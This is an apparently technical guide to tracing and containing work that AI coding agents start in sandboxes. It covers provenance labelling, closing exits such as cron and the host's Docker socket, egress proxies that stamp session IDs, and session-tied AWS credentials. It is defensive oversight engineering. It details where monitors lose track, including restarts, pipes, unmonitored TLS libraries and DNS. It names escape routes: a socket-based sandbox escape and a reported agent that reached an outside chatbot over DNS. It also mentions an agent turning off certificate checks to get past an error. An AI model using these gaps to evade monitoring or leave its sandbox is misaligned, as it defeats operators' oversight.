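Both tools connect the job to the agent, but only AgentLoupe's label distinguishes this prompt from others. If `rerun.py` opened a network connection, AgentLoupe would label the connection as well, but Agent-Warden would not record it.

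The two tools also differ in when a file's label passes to a process. AgentLoupe transfers the label when the process opens the file, and Agent-Warden when the process reads from it. If a program opens a log before the agent writes to it and then keeps reading new lines, only Agent-Warden's rule would label the program. Tests of label-based recorders should include a program that reads this way.

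The rule for exiting processes matters in Cui and colleagues' own test, where a monitoring script starts the `cat` command to read the agent's file. Suppose the script receives the contents through a pipe, a channel between two processes. AgentLoupe labels `cat`, but none of its published rules passes the label through a pipe to the script. Agent-Warden marks the script when `cat` ends, so whatever the script writes afterwards stays in the chain. But it marks the script even if the script ignores what `cat` printed.

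### When labels spread too far

After cron loads the file, it keeps S17's label, and every process it starts inherits the label. If cron starts a job at 04:00 to compress the machine's old logs, the compressed logs carry the label, and so does any program that later reads them. An operator who stopped everything with S17's label would also stop the log job.

Researchers call this dependence explosion. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar) traces it to long-running programs and to files that many programs share. For example, the shell's history file links every shell on the machine to every earlier one. In a simulated attack, tracing forward from the malicious program led to tens of thousands of items. Six years later, *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion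 Detection* (2026) still describes dependence explosion as a recurring challenge.

The underlying difficulty is that the kernel can't detect which of a program's inputs led to which output. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a program converts two images in one run, and the kernel has to record each new image as coming from both originals. They solved this by changing the program to report which input belonged to which output, but that solution again depends on the program itself.

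Hossain and colleagues instead let a harmless program's label fade over time, and fade further when the program writes to a file. In their tests, this cut false alarms by more than a factor of ten and made the graphs 35 times smaller without losing significant attacker activity. The method assumes that a program that has read something harmful will misbehave soon afterwards. Cron loads S17's file at about 16:11 and acts on it at 03:00, so cron's label could fade before the job starts.

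The job might still get the label back, because Python reads `rerun.py`, which the agent wrote. A simpler measure for cron could therefore be to exempt the daemon from carrying labels and rely on the labels of the scripts it runs. Log compression would then stay unlabelled, while the job that runs `rerun.py` would be labelled. But this fails if the schedule calls a program that was already on the machine, because then only the cron file links the job to the agent.

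A more serious error occurs when two sessions share one cron. Suppose session S18 schedules a job after S17 has scheduled one. Under AgentLoupe's published rules, cron opens S18's file but keeps S17's label, because the guard rejects a label from another session. S18's job would then start with S17's label. The log would contain the rejected transfer, so a careful investigator could correct the mistake, but an automatic clean-up of S17 would kill S18's job. Agent-Warden would put the same mark on both jobs, and CamFlow could give both jobs both labels. Bao and colleagues report the cron case for a single session only, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

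Nobody has measured how often these errors occur in practice. Bao and colleagues state that AgentLoupe's rates of false and missed links are unknown. Cui and colleagues repeatedly ran only one chain, and its delay was tens of seconds, compared with 11 hours in S17.

Long delays matter because Agent-Warden keeps its file marks in memory. A restart erases them, and they can also be lost when memory runs short and the kernel drops its entries for unused files. After a restart, cron reloads an unmarked file and starts an unmarked job. AgentLoupe's labels are in memory too, and its paper doesn't describe a way to restore them. CamFlow has a kernel build option for persistent provenance state, but it is off by default. If the operator stores the log of earlier events on another machine, it survives the restart, and an investigator can still look up who wrote the cron file.

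Each tool also misses some activity. Agent-Warden doesn't follow sockets, pipes or files that programs map directly into memory. Because it doesn't follow sockets, it loses track of the work when a program sends a request to Docker's daemon. AgentLoupe recognises prompts only in traffic that passes through the encryption functions it monitors, which by default are those of OpenSSL and BoringSSL. If a harness uses another library, AgentLoupe can't start a chain until someone adapts the tool.

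All these systems also assume the kernel is trustworthy. Code with control of the kernel could change the labels or the log, so an agent that needs administrator rights should have them only inside a virtual machine. Any of these recorders would then have to run in the virtual machine's own kernel. A recorder in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can observe a virtual machine from outside, but none of the four systems works that way.

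### Closing the exits

For many sandboxes, removing the programs that could start work on the agent's behalf is easier than tracing that work. If S17's sandbox has no cron, the scheduled job never starts.

| Exit | How to close it | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Leave cron out of the sandbox image | Jobs that should run later |
| Service manager | Run none in the sandbox and block access to the host's | Services that restart by themselves |
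| Host's container daemon | Do not mount its socket | Containers, unless the sandbox has its own daemon |
| Files shared between sessions | Mount none, or mount them read-only | Notes and instructions that carry over |
| Background processes | Delete the sandbox when the session ends | Unfinished uploads |

After the operator removes cron, a scheduled job can fail to run without any error. If the directory `/etc/cron.d` still exists, `bench.py` writes its file successfully and the model may tell the user that it has scheduled the job. If the directory is missing, the script stops and returns an error to the model. The operator should therefore tell the agent that the sandbox has no scheduler. When a task requires later work, the platform can offer scheduling as a tool. The platform would save the session and tool call with each request, then start the job in a new sandbox with that record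 attached.

The container socket is the most important way out of the process tree to block. Docker's *Advanced configurations*, written for an earlier version of the company's agent sandboxes, warns that an agent with access to the host's socket can start or stop any container and may be able to escape the sandbox. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the Claude Code setting that permits access to such sockets.

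Agents that build software often need containers. Docker's current sandboxes run each agent in a small virtual machine with its own Docker daemon, so any containers the agent starts stay inside the sandbox. Docker says the agent has no direct path to the host's processes or daemon. Each sandbox also keeps its own images, so it may have to download ones that another sandbox already has.

Another approach is to block all Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine and carry requests to services such as Docker's daemon and systemd. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting* reports that recent versions of Claude Code's shell sandbox on Linux use a system-call filter that stops programs from creating these sockets. The filter also blocks access to the helper programs that hold keys for SSH and for signing code. A `git push` can then fail with "Permission denied", an error that doesn't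 identify the sandbox as the cause.

Claude Code's shell sandbox is also only a partial barrier. Anthropic says it restricts shell commands, but the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs at set points) still run directly on the host. A file tool could therefore edit a shared `AGENTS.md` even if no shell command could. Containers, virtual machines and Anthropic's cloud sessions enclose the whole harness, so they are better suited to operators who want to restrict these tools as well as shell commands.

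Deletion needs an explicit step as well. Docker notes that its sandboxes persist after the agent exits, and that starting an agent again in the same directory reconnects to the existing sandbox. Two sessions could then share one by accident. To prevent this, the platform can create a sandbox without a shared directory and name it after the session:

```bash
sbx create --name s17 claude
sbx run --name s17
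```

When the session ends, the platform copies out the results and deletes the sandbox and its files. It should check for background work first. Deleting S17's sandbox as soon as the tool call returned would stop `upload.py` before it had sent its 20 requests. If the user wanted those uploads, the platform should wait for the script to finish, up to a fixed time limit.

Some connections to the host can remain. Docker's sandboxes can share a folder of skills, which are reusable instructions for agents. Docker describes this folder as read-only by default in one place and as read-write in another, so operators should set the folder's access themselves. The sandbox may also forward requests to the host's SSH key program. The keys stay on the host, but the agent's code can use them to log in to other machines. Deleting the sandbox doesn't stop anything the code started there, including the three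 cloud machines in S17.

### Choosing between labels and closed exits

Closing the exits is the better choice for a sandbox that serves one session, such as one for a benchmark, a test run or an ordinary coding task. It doesn't slow the agent down, and it prevents the leftover work that labels would only trace. It's also simple to test. The operator runs a script that tries each exit, then deletes the sandbox and checks that nothing is still running.

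Labels make sense on machines that must stay in use after the agent's session ends. For example, a developer's own computer already has a scheduler, a service manager and years of files, and an agent that administers a server may have to write cron jobs as part of its task. The operator can start with audit rules for the few most important directories, then add label tracking if investigators keep finding links that the rules miss. Labels can suggest where to look, but their error rates are unknown, so someone should check each process before killing it.

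Many teams will want disposable sandboxes and a shared project folder. In that setup, the folder is the main local route from one session to another, so a complete label system would be more than they need. The platform can save each session's changes as a separate Git commit with the session ID in the message. If a later session follows a strange instruction in `AGENTS.md`, `git blame AGENTS.md` shows which commit last changed each line, and the commit message identifies the session.

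## Adding the session's identity to outgoing traffic

Once a session has its own sandbox and no shared daemon to hand work to, most of what it can still affect lies across the network. S17 sends 63 requests, and the servers that receive them log a time and an address but no session. An egress proxy, a server outside the sandbox through which all outgoing traffic must pass, can supply the missing identifier without any help from `bench.py`. It takes five steps:

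1. The platform removes every direct route from the sandbox to the network.
2. The platform sends the traffic to the proxy, either through a setting that programs read or by forced redirection.
3. The proxy works out the session from the connection itself, never from what the program sends.
4. The proxy removes any identity header the program supplied and writes a trusted one.
5. The proxy logs the request and forwards it.

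### Leaving a single way out

A proxy's log is complete only if no traffic can go around the proxy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls, puts the agent on an internal network whose only route out is the gateway. Podala Narasimha gets a similar result on Kubernetes by blocking all outgoing traffic except to the cluster's name server, the gateway and a few named hosts, such as the model's API. Traffic to those named hosts never reaches the gateway's log, so an operator who wants a full record would need to drop that exception.

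Most programs find a proxy through the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. `httpx` reads them by default, so `bench.py` would use the proxy without any changes to its code. If the sandbox has no other route, a program that ignores these variables fails, which keeps the log complete but breaks the agent's work.

Forced redirection also covers those programs. Freestyle's *How to Inspect Sandbox Traffic with mitmproxy* describes a complete setup in which the sandbox's default IPv4 and IPv6 routes lead to a machine running mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy. That machine's firewall redirects traffic on TCP ports 80 and 443 to mitmproxy and rejects traffic on UDP port 443, so programs that try HTTP/3 fall back to ordinary HTTPS. Traffic on other ports passes through uninspected, so the operator has to log or block it separately.

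The kernel can redirect connections too. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) attaches a small eBPF program to the agent's cgroup. When a process in the group opens a TCP connection, the program saves the intended destination and replaces it with the address of a local interceptor. The real server receives no packet until a separate verifier approves the connection. In a comparison, a raw-socket connection bypassed a proxy that relied on settings, but the kernel hook held it.

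The hold added a median of 4.3 milliseconds per connection, measured on one machine without network delay. Even if each of S17's 63 requests opened its own connection, the delay would total about 0.27 seconds. The prototype handles only IPv4, so an operator would have to block IPv6 in the sandbox.

### Identifying the session from the connection

`bench.py` may send a session ID that is forged or left over from a script the agent copied, so the proxy needs to identify the session from evidence the program can't control.

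The simplest way to get the session's identity is to give each sandbox its own proxy listener. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) does this for coding agents that share a workstation. The proxy identifies an agent by the listener that accepts its connections, so a program can't impersonate another agent by putting that agent's name in an `X-Aegis-Agent` header. On macOS, a kernel rule lets the sandbox connect only to its own listener's port. On Linux, the sandbox has no network and reaches its listener through a socket file on the host. The sandbox can also see other sandboxes' socket files, so every connection must include a random token that belongs to one sandbox.

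Zhao ran 80 scripted attacks, including attempts to send data out through the proxy and through direct sockets, and none succeeded. This is evidence about containment more than about the accuracy of the log.

A private network address can also identify the session if each sandbox has its own. In Freestyle's setup, the proxy receives the sandbox's private address as the source of each connection, and the platform looks up which virtual machine held it. The public address can't distinguish the sandboxes behind the proxy because they all share it. Another virtual machine can later receive the same private address, so the platform has to record when each machine held it.

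*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that issues each agent a certificate when it starts. A gateway reads the certificate during the encryption handshake and passes the agent's identity on to internal services. By default, the platform stops an agent after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity. The next message in the conversation starts a new instance with a new identity, so a long task may have several, and someone has to record which identities belong to it.

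None of this helps if two sessions share a machine and an address. In that case, Gopalakrishna's method is the better choice. The kernel gives each socket a number, called a socket cookie, that the program can't set. The interceptor uses this cookie to look up the process ID, the cgroup and the pod. It also records a hash of the program file, so renaming a program doesn't disguise it. The method therefore links each connection to the process that opened it, which an ordinary proxy log doesn't do.

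### One request through the proxy

Suppose S17's sandbox has the private address 10.100.0.17, and the company that runs the agent also runs `data.example`. The proxy can decrypt the sandbox's HTTPS traffic, by a method explained below. In mitmproxy, a short add-on in Python is enough for steps 3 to 5:

```python
import json, time
from mitmproxy import http

SESSIONS = {"10.100.0.17": "S17"}        # the platform keeps this up to date
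INTERNAL = {"data.example"}
IDENTITY = ["x-agent-session", "traceparent", "tracestate", "baggage"]

def request(flow: http.HTTPFlow):
    address, port = flow.client_conn.peername[:2]
    session = SESSIONS.get(address)
    host = flow.client_conn.sni or flow.request.host
    headers = flow.request.headers
    supplied = {h: headers.pop(h) for h in IDENTITY if h in headers}
    if session is None:
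        flow.response = http.Response.make(403)
    elif host in INTERNAL:
        headers["x-agent-session"] = session
    print(json.dumps({
        "time": time.strftime("%H:%M:%S"), "session": session,
        "source": f"{address}:{port}", "method": flow.request.method,
        "host": host, "path": flow.request.path.split("?")[0],
        "supplied": supplied}), flush=True)
```

To show step 4 at work, assume the agent copied a header from an older script, so that `bench.py` sends session S12's identifier. Its eighth request leaves the sandbox like this:

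```
GET /part/7 HTTP/1.1
Host: data.example
Accept: */*
Accept-Encoding: gzip, deflate
Connection: keep-alive
User-Agent: python-httpx/0.28.1
X-Agent-Session: S12
```

`data.example` receives this:

```
GET /part/7 HTTP/1.1
Host: data.example
Accept: */*
Accept-Encoding: gzip, deflate
Connection: keep-alive
User-Agent: python-httpx/0.28.1
x-agent-session: S17
```

The proxy writes one line to its log:

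```
{"time": "16:10:42", "session": "S17", "source": "10.100.0.17:51234",
 "method": "GET", "host": "data.example", "path": "/part/7",
 "supplied": {"x-agent-session": "S12"}}
```

The add-on recognises internal hosts by the server name in the encryption handshake, which mitmproxy checks against the server's certificate. A program can put any name in the `Host` header, so relying on it could send the session ID to an external host. The log leaves out everything after the question mark in a URL because programs often put keys and personal data there.

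A `traceparent` value from an instrumented script may be correct and more precise than anything the proxy could add. This version removes the value from the request but logs it as a lead. An operator who wants to keep the script's spans connected can let the value through to internal services, as long as nobody treats it as proof.

Each of the 63 requests gets a log line with the right session. `upload.py` uses the same address as `bench.py`, so its 20 requests are covered even though they come after the tool call has ended. Any request from the 03:00 job would be covered too. The header helps on the receiving side only if the owner of `data.example` configures the server to store it.

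### Identifying the tool call

The source address identifies the session but not the tool call within it. A proxy that has only the address must guess the tool call from timing, which fails for the late requests from `upload.py`.

A separate proxy login for each tool call avoids the guess. The wrapper that already runs each shell command can set it:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
LOGIN=$(new-proxy-login "$TRACEPARENT")      # for example call-0093:k7Qm2x
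export HTTPS_PROXY="http://$LOGIN@proxy.example:3128"
export HTTP_PROXY="$HTTPS_PROXY" https_proxy="$HTTPS_PROXY" http_proxy="$HTTPS_PROXY"
exec bash -c "$1"
```

`new-proxy-login` is a placeholder for a platform service that creates a name and password and stores them with the call's trace context. To reach an HTTPS server, a program first sends the proxy a CONNECT request, which contains the destination and the login. The program and the server start encrypting only after this request, so the proxy can identify the call without decrypting anything. If the proxy does decrypt the traffic, it can write a `traceparent` header with the tool span as the parent, and the spans from `data.example` then appear in the harness trace under the call that caused them.

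Because `upload.py` inherits the login, the proxy can link its requests to the right call however late they arrive. The scheduled job has no login, so the proxy should log its requests with the session and mark the call as unknown. A server that the agent leaves running keeps the login of the call that started it, so requests it makes for later calls are wrongly linked to the first one, as they are with an inherited `TRACEPARENT`. Any process in the session can read the login, so the link to the call is weaker evidence than the link to the session.

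Programs send a login only when they know they are using a proxy, so a login can't identify the session when traffic is forcibly redirected. In that case, the operator can match two existing logs by cgroup. Gopalakrishna's interceptor records the cgroup of each connection, and the wrapper's log links that cgroup to a span if every tool call has its own subgroup. The published interceptor maps cgroups only to pods, so it would need to be extended.

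### What encryption hides

At the start of an HTTPS connection, the program usually sends the server's name unencrypted in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can log this name, the address, the port, the time and the amount of data. It can't read the path or add a header, so an investigator would learn that S17 contacted `cloud.example` but not that it ordered three machines.

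The server name (SNI) can also be misleading. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that its firewall normally matches only the SNI, and that some providers accept a request whose `Host` header differs from it. The firewall log would then list a different site from the one that handled the request. Some clients encrypt the name, and the proxy in Tracekit Box, described below, refuses those connections because it has to read the name.

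The proxy can log each request separately and change its headers if it intercepts the encrypted connection. Programs recognise servers by their certificates, which a certificate authority (CA) signs. The operator creates a local CA and installs its certificate in the sandbox. When `bench.py` connects to `data.example`, the proxy presents a certificate for that name signed by the local CA, decrypts the request, and opens its own encrypted connection to the real server.

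Programs fail when they don't trust the local CA, and many don't consult the system's list of trusted certificates. Freestyle's guide covers the common cases:

| Client | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| `curl` and others that use the system list | Install the certificate and run `update-ca-certificates` |
| Python with Requests | Set `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` |
| Python with HTTPX | Set `SSL_CERT_FILE` |
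| Node.js | Set `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` before the process starts |
| Java | Import the certificate with `keytool` |
| Containers inside the sandbox | Install the certificate and settings in each container |
| Programs that accept only one fixed certificate | Exclude the host from interception |

S17 belongs in the third row. Without that variable, `bench.py` would stop with a certificate error at its first download. The model might then get around the error by turning off certificate checks, which works in the sandbox but leaves the script unsafe to use anywhere else. Setting the variables in the sandbox image prevents this.

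The CA's private key needs protection too, because anyone who obtains it can impersonate any site to the sandboxes that trust it. Giving each sandbox its own CA limits the damage. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a temporary CA of this kind, and Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes one that the firewall creates when needed. E2B, which also hosts sandboxes for agents, currently generates a CA on each of its machines, so a sandbox that resumes on another machine may get a new one. A program that loaded the old certificate at start-up then rejects connections until it restarts or reloads its certificates.

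Gopalakrishna also tested a way to read requests without a local CA. An eBPF program copies what the agent's process passes to its encryption library, and the interceptor holds the encrypted data until a classifier has scored the copy. The connection stays encrypted all the way to the real server, so this method can log a request's path but can't add a header. It works for OpenSSL and Go's TLS library. It copies at most the first 16 KiB of each write and needs another decoder to read compressed HTTP/2 headers. Gopalakrishna recommends it for honest agents that may receive hostile instructions, and relies on holding the connection for hostile code.

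### Headers added by the kernel

Code in the kernel can read traffic, and for some traffic it can also add the header, which might make the proxy unnecessary there. OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI* says that OBI, the project's eBPF instrumentation, can write a `traceparent` header into outgoing HTTP requests from programs in any language, once an operator turns the feature on.

OBI would add no headers to S17's requests, because `bench.py` sends everything over HTTPS. OBI can't write into an encrypted request, so it attaches the trace context to the network packets instead. Only other services that run OBI read it there, and a proxy discards it along with the original packets. Go programs are an exception, because OBI can change their requests before encryption. Making that change requires high privileges on the host, and many machines with Secure Boot don't allow it.

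Even where OBI can add a header, its value may not identify the session. OBI takes the trace context from the request a program is handling and generates a new one if it finds none. A script that an agent starts from a shell isn't handling a request, so its header would probably begin an unrelated trace. If the program has already set a `traceparent`, OBI keeps it, which is right for ordinary tracing but means the value can't serve as a trusted label. OBI suits unencrypted traffic between a company's own services, where it can pass on an identifier that the proxy has already added.

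### Requests that cannot carry the header

**Other protocols.** SSH connections, database sessions and name lookups have no HTTP headers to carry the session's identity. Vercel's firewall, for example, can filter connections to Postgres databases by host name but ignores any header rules for them. The proxy can still log the session, destination, port and time, and an investigator can look for the same connection in the server's log. An internal database can instead give each session its own login.

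Name lookups (DNS) need attention because they leave the sandbox even when nothing else does. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter didn't cover. If the proxy looks up all names itself, the sandbox needs no DNS access and the lookups can go into the same log. When an operator filters by domain, E2B allows all kinds of traffic to Google's public name server by default, but the operator can block it.

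**Signed requests.** Some cloud APIs require a signature calculated from the address, the body and a list of headers. The proxy can usually add a header that isn't on the list, but if it changes or removes a listed one, the signature becomes invalid and the server rejects the request. The proxy should forward signed requests unchanged and log them, unless it has the key to re-sign them.

Some servers reject headers they don't recognise, so the operator should send a test request with the new header to each internal service before adding it for every session.

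### Which servers should receive the identifier

A session ID sent to an outside company lets that company link all of a session's requests, even those made from different accounts. Over time, the company could estimate how many agents a customer runs and on what schedule. The operator gains little from sending the ID, because the outside server is unlikely to store the header.

The better rule is to add the header to requests for internal services and to log external requests without adding it. The add-on above follows this rule, since `cloud.example` isn't in its list of internal hosts. It also removes `traceparent` and `baggage` from external requests. Removing `baggage` is especially important because applications sometimes put user or customer IDs in it. If an outside company agrees to help trace problems, the proxy can send a new random ID with each request and record in its own log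 which session the ID belongs to.

Interception also reduces privacy inside the company. Freestyle warns that the proxy has access to passwords, cookies and the content of every request. Tracing lineage requires only a few fields from each request, so the log should contain only those.

### Tracekit Box: every exit on the host

Ghosh's system applies the single-exit approach to everything that leaves the sandbox. Each job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card, connected only to its host through a channel called vsock. Over this channel, the host provides a fixed set of exits: commands, network connections, secrets, model calls, and a patch with the job's file changes. At each exit, a separate program called a signer, which the virtual machine can't reach, approves or refuses the action or signs a record of it. All records from one virtual machine form a single run, so if each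 session gets its own virtual machine, every record is already labeled with its session.

All 13 end-to-end checks passed on a real host. One confirmed that the virtual machine had no network interface, and another that the proxy refused to connect to the address where cloud providers serve machine credentials. In a demonstration, Ghosh tried several of the exits by hand and got 102 signed records. Of these, 46 were decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections, and another 46 gave the results of those actions. The remaining ten covered the box's settings, refusals, an approval, one use of a secret, and the start and end of the run.

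The checks are good evidence that the exits work as designed in ordinary cases, but each covers only one example of its kind. Ghosh hasn't measured the system's speed or tested it against a capable agent trying to get out.

Box's records would explain only part of S17. Box records connections rather than individual requests. It also records every use of a secret, so the three cloud calls would be clearer if the operator gave it the cloud key as a secret. The record of a connection includes its destination but not the command that opened it, so an investigator would have to use timing to link the two.

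By design, Box doesn't record processes inside the virtual machine, so the six `./bench` runs would leave no trace without a recorder in the guest. Box controls which hosts an agent can contact, but not what the agent sends them. An allowed service that fetches pages for its callers could pass data on to a host that isn't in the record, and the operator can address this only by allowing fewer hosts. Box doesn't support SSH or UDP, and it uses only HTTP/1.1 on the connections it decrypts. Programs that accept only a fixed certificate fail if the operator sets Box to decrypt all connections.

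If Box can't save an important record, such as the use of a secret, it stops the virtual machine and logs the gap. This approach is worth copying even in a simpler proxy.

### What hosted sandboxes offer

Operators who rent sandboxes can often get a session label from the provider's proxy. With Cloudflare, the operator writes a handler that runs outside the sandbox for each outgoing request and receives the container's ID. The handler can log the request and set headers. Vercel can forward requests to the operator's proxy with a signed token containing the sandbox's ID. The proxy can check the signature, so it doesn't have to trust the network in between.

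E2B adds fixed headers to requests for chosen hosts, so a platform could create S17's sandbox with a rule that adds `X-Agent-Session: S17` to requests for `data.example`. E2B can also insert an identity token that its proxy creates for each request. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* describes similar rules for each domain. Blaxel also inserts headers and adds its own request ID, but Blaxel's *Proxy* calls the feature a public preview and advises against using it in production.

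| Product | What links a request to its sandbox | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Sandbox | Container ID, passed to the operator's handler | Cloudflare's plain Containers product doesn't intercept HTTPS until the operator sets `interceptHttps` |
| Vercel Sandbox | Signed token with the sandbox ID | Internet access is unrestricted by default, and requests that match no forwarding rule skip the operator's proxy |
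| E2B | A fixed header or an identity token | The rules are in beta, don't apply to plain HTTP, and disappear if a later network update omits them |
| Freestyle | Private source address | Ports other than 80 and 443 pass without inspection |
| Docker sandboxes | A separate proxy on the host for each sandbox | The filter checks domains but not the content of the traffic |

In each case the provider's ID identifies a sandbox, and the platform still has to store which session used it.

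### Testing the proxy

The known script from the earlier audit also works here, with a few extra checks:

1. **Ignore the settings.** Send a request with all proxy variables removed. With forced redirection it should succeed and appear in the log, and without redirection it should fail. E2B notes that a blocked connection can look open from inside its sandboxes, so the test should wait for an actual response from the server.
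2. **Try the other routes.** Repeat the request over IPv6, over UDP and on an unusual port. Each attempt should fail or leave a log entry.
3. **Send a false label.** Send another session's ID to an internal test server, which should receive the true one.
4. **Run two sessions at once.** The log should contain 63 requests for each, and none with an unknown session.
5. **Stop the proxy.** All outgoing traffic should stop with it. If any request still succeeds, the sandbox has another way out.

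The last check also shows that when a proxy fails, every sandbox behind it goes offline. Operators who run many sessions will want at least two proxies that send their logs to the same place.

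## Replacing raw cloud credentials with credentials tied to a session

The proxy's log links S17 to three orders sent to `cloud.example`. Only the provider's log shows which machines those orders created and what later calls did to them, but it lists all three orders under `build-team`, the owner of the key that `bench.py` found in a file. An extra header wouldn't add S17 to that log, because a cloud provider records the identity behind the credential. The platform has to give the session its own credential.

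AWS, Amazon's cloud service, has a full procedure for this. Suppose `bench.py` requests its three machines from AWS by calling `RunInstances` once for each.

### The same call with two kinds of credential

AWS keeps its audit log in a service called CloudTrail. Each entry has a `userIdentity` element, and AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists the fields it can contain. With S17's values filled in, one order for a machine looks like this under each kind of credential:

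| Field | Shared long-lived key | Temporary credential issued for S17 |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | `IAMUser` | `AssumedRole` |
| `principalId` | `AIDAJ45Q7YFFAREXAMPLE` | `AROAIDPPEZS35WEXAMPLE:S17` |
| `arn` (ends in) | `user/build-team` | `assumed-role/agent-bench/S17` |
| `accessKeyId` | `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` | `ASIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` |
| `userName` | `build-team` | Absent |
| `creationDate` | Absent | `2026-12-04T16:09:41Z` |
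| `sourceIdentity` | Absent | `S17` |

The middle column has the same values for the two developers and 50 sessions that share the `build-team` key. Sandboxes behind one proxy also have the same network address in their entries.

Elastic's *AWS STS Role Chaining* explains that key IDs start with `ASIA` for temporary credentials and `AKIA` for long-lived keys. CloudTrail sometimes leaves the key ID empty for security reasons, so searches should also use the `type` field.

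### Issuing the credential on AWS

An AWS role is a set of permissions that trusted callers can borrow for a limited time by making a request called AssumeRole. For S17, the platform needs a role named `agent-bench` with only the permissions that benchmarks require. It also needs a small issuing service that runs outside the sandbox under its own role, `session-issuer`.

1. An administrator gives `agent-bench` a trust policy, which determines who may assume the role. Only `session-issuer` is on the list.
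2. When S17 opens, the issuing service sends an AssumeRole request that includes the session's identifier.
3. AWS returns an access key ID, a secret key and a session token.
4. The platform passes these three values to the sandbox, where AWS's libraries find them in environment variables.
5. Before the credential expires, the issuing service requests another with the same identifier.

The trust policy for step 1 could be:

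```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/session-issuer"},
      "Action": ["sts:AssumeRole", "sts:SetSourceIdentity"],
      "Condition": {"StringLike": {"sts:SourceIdentity": "S*"}} },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/session-issuer"},
      "Action": "sts:TagSession" }
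  ]
}
```

The condition makes AWS reject any request that lacks a source identity beginning with "S". The issuing role needs the same three permissions in its own policy. Step 2 is then one command:

```bash
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/agent-bench \
  --role-session-name S17 \
  --source-identity S17 \
  --tags Key=task,Value=T-318 Key=harness,Value=claude-code \
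  --transitive-tag-keys task \
  --duration-seconds 3600
```

The command attaches the session's identity in three ways. They differ in what happens when the session uses its credential to assume another role, which AWS calls role chaining.

| Value | Limits | After role chaining | Where CloudTrail records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session name | Required; 2–64 characters | The caller chooses a new one | `principalId` and `arn` of every call |
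| Source identity | 2–64 characters; can't begin with `aws:` | Persists, and nobody can change it | The AssumeRole request and every later call |
| Session tags | Up to 50; keys up to 128 characters, values up to 256 | Lost, unless the request marks them as transitive | The AssumeRole request |

The source identity is the best place for the session's identifier because it persists through chaining, and a typical 36-character session ID fits within the limit. The platform can then use the session name to record something more specific, such as the tool call. If it issues a separate credential for each call, a session name like `S17-call-0093` links each machine to the call that requested it, while the source identity stays `S17`.

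Tags can hold details such as the task number, but they aren't among the fields of `userIdentity`, so an investigator has to find the AssumeRole entry first and match its key ID to the later calls. AWS's *AssumeRole* warns that tags and any extra policies share a compressed size limit, so a request can fail even if each tag is within its own length limit.

A credential can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, and lasts one hour by default. Chaining lowers the maximum to one hour, and this applies to S17's own credential because the issuing service runs under a role. Running processes keep the old environment variables after a renewal, so for longer sessions the platform should serve credentials from a local address that AWS's libraries can query again. Short lifetimes also limit how long a leftover copy works. If `rerun.py` tried to use a saved copy of S17's credential at 03:00, almost 11 hours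 after the benchmark, AWS would refuse it.

According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, AWS doesn't control the value of the source identity, so any caller that the trust policy allows could enter another session's ID and put wrong labels in the log. The trust policy should therefore never allow the agent's code as a caller. The issuing service must also run without a source identity of its own, because otherwise AWS would deny every attempt to set a different value for S17.

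When a session uses its credential on resources in another company's account, the session name appears in that company's log, so a random ID protects privacy better than a customer's name. CloudTrail does not record some activity, such as reads of individual stored files, unless the operator turns on logging of data events.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft

Google Cloud's counterpart to a role is a service account, an identity for software, and a platform can request a short-lived token for it. The audit log then lists the service account in `principalEmail` and the caller that requested the token in `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`. The request has no field for a session name, so sessions that share a service account look the same in the log.

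Google's workload identity federation solves this. The platform signs its own token with S17 as the subject, Google exchanges it for a Google token, and the audit log records the subject in `principalSubject`. If a service doesn't accept federated identities directly, the platform can use the federated token to request a service account token, and the log records the subject in the delegation field instead.

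On Microsoft's Azure, the platform can't choose a session name either, but each access token contains a unique identifier, `uti`, and Azure's Activity Log includes fields from the token in its entries. The platform can request a separate token for each session and store the `uti` with the session ID. Microsoft's libraries reuse cached tokens, so operators should run two sessions at once and check that their identifiers differ.

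### Identities and marks for agents

Microsoft and Google also offer identities made for agents. Microsoft Entra Agent ID registers agents in a company's directory, alongside its employees and applications, and creates agents of the same kind from a shared blueprint. Google gives each agent on its managed agent runtime its own identity. Both let an investigator separate an agent's calls from those of people and other software. But one agent may run hundreds of sessions under the same identity, so the investigator still needs the federated subject or the `uti`.

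AWS instead marks requests that come through the MCP servers it hosts, which let agents use its services. One of these servers covers more than 15,000 AWS functions. For each request, AWS sets `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to true and puts the server's name in `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`. Administrators can use these values in policies, for instance to let agents read stored files but not delete them. Policies written for the preview need checking because AWS has since retired the permissions they relied on, so a rule that denies `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` no longer blocks anything.

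S17's three orders would lack the marks because `bench.py` calls AWS directly. The marks also show which route a request took, not which session it came from. A role that only agents can assume, such as `agent-bench`, distinguishes agents from people on every route.

### Keeping the real key outside the sandbox

A temporary credential in the sandbox is still a secret that the agent's code can read, print or send elsewhere. In a stricter design, the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and a proxy outside it adds the real key. For the original `bench.py`, which sends its key in a header, this takes five steps:

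1. The operator replaces the key in `/work/cloud.key` with a placeholder.
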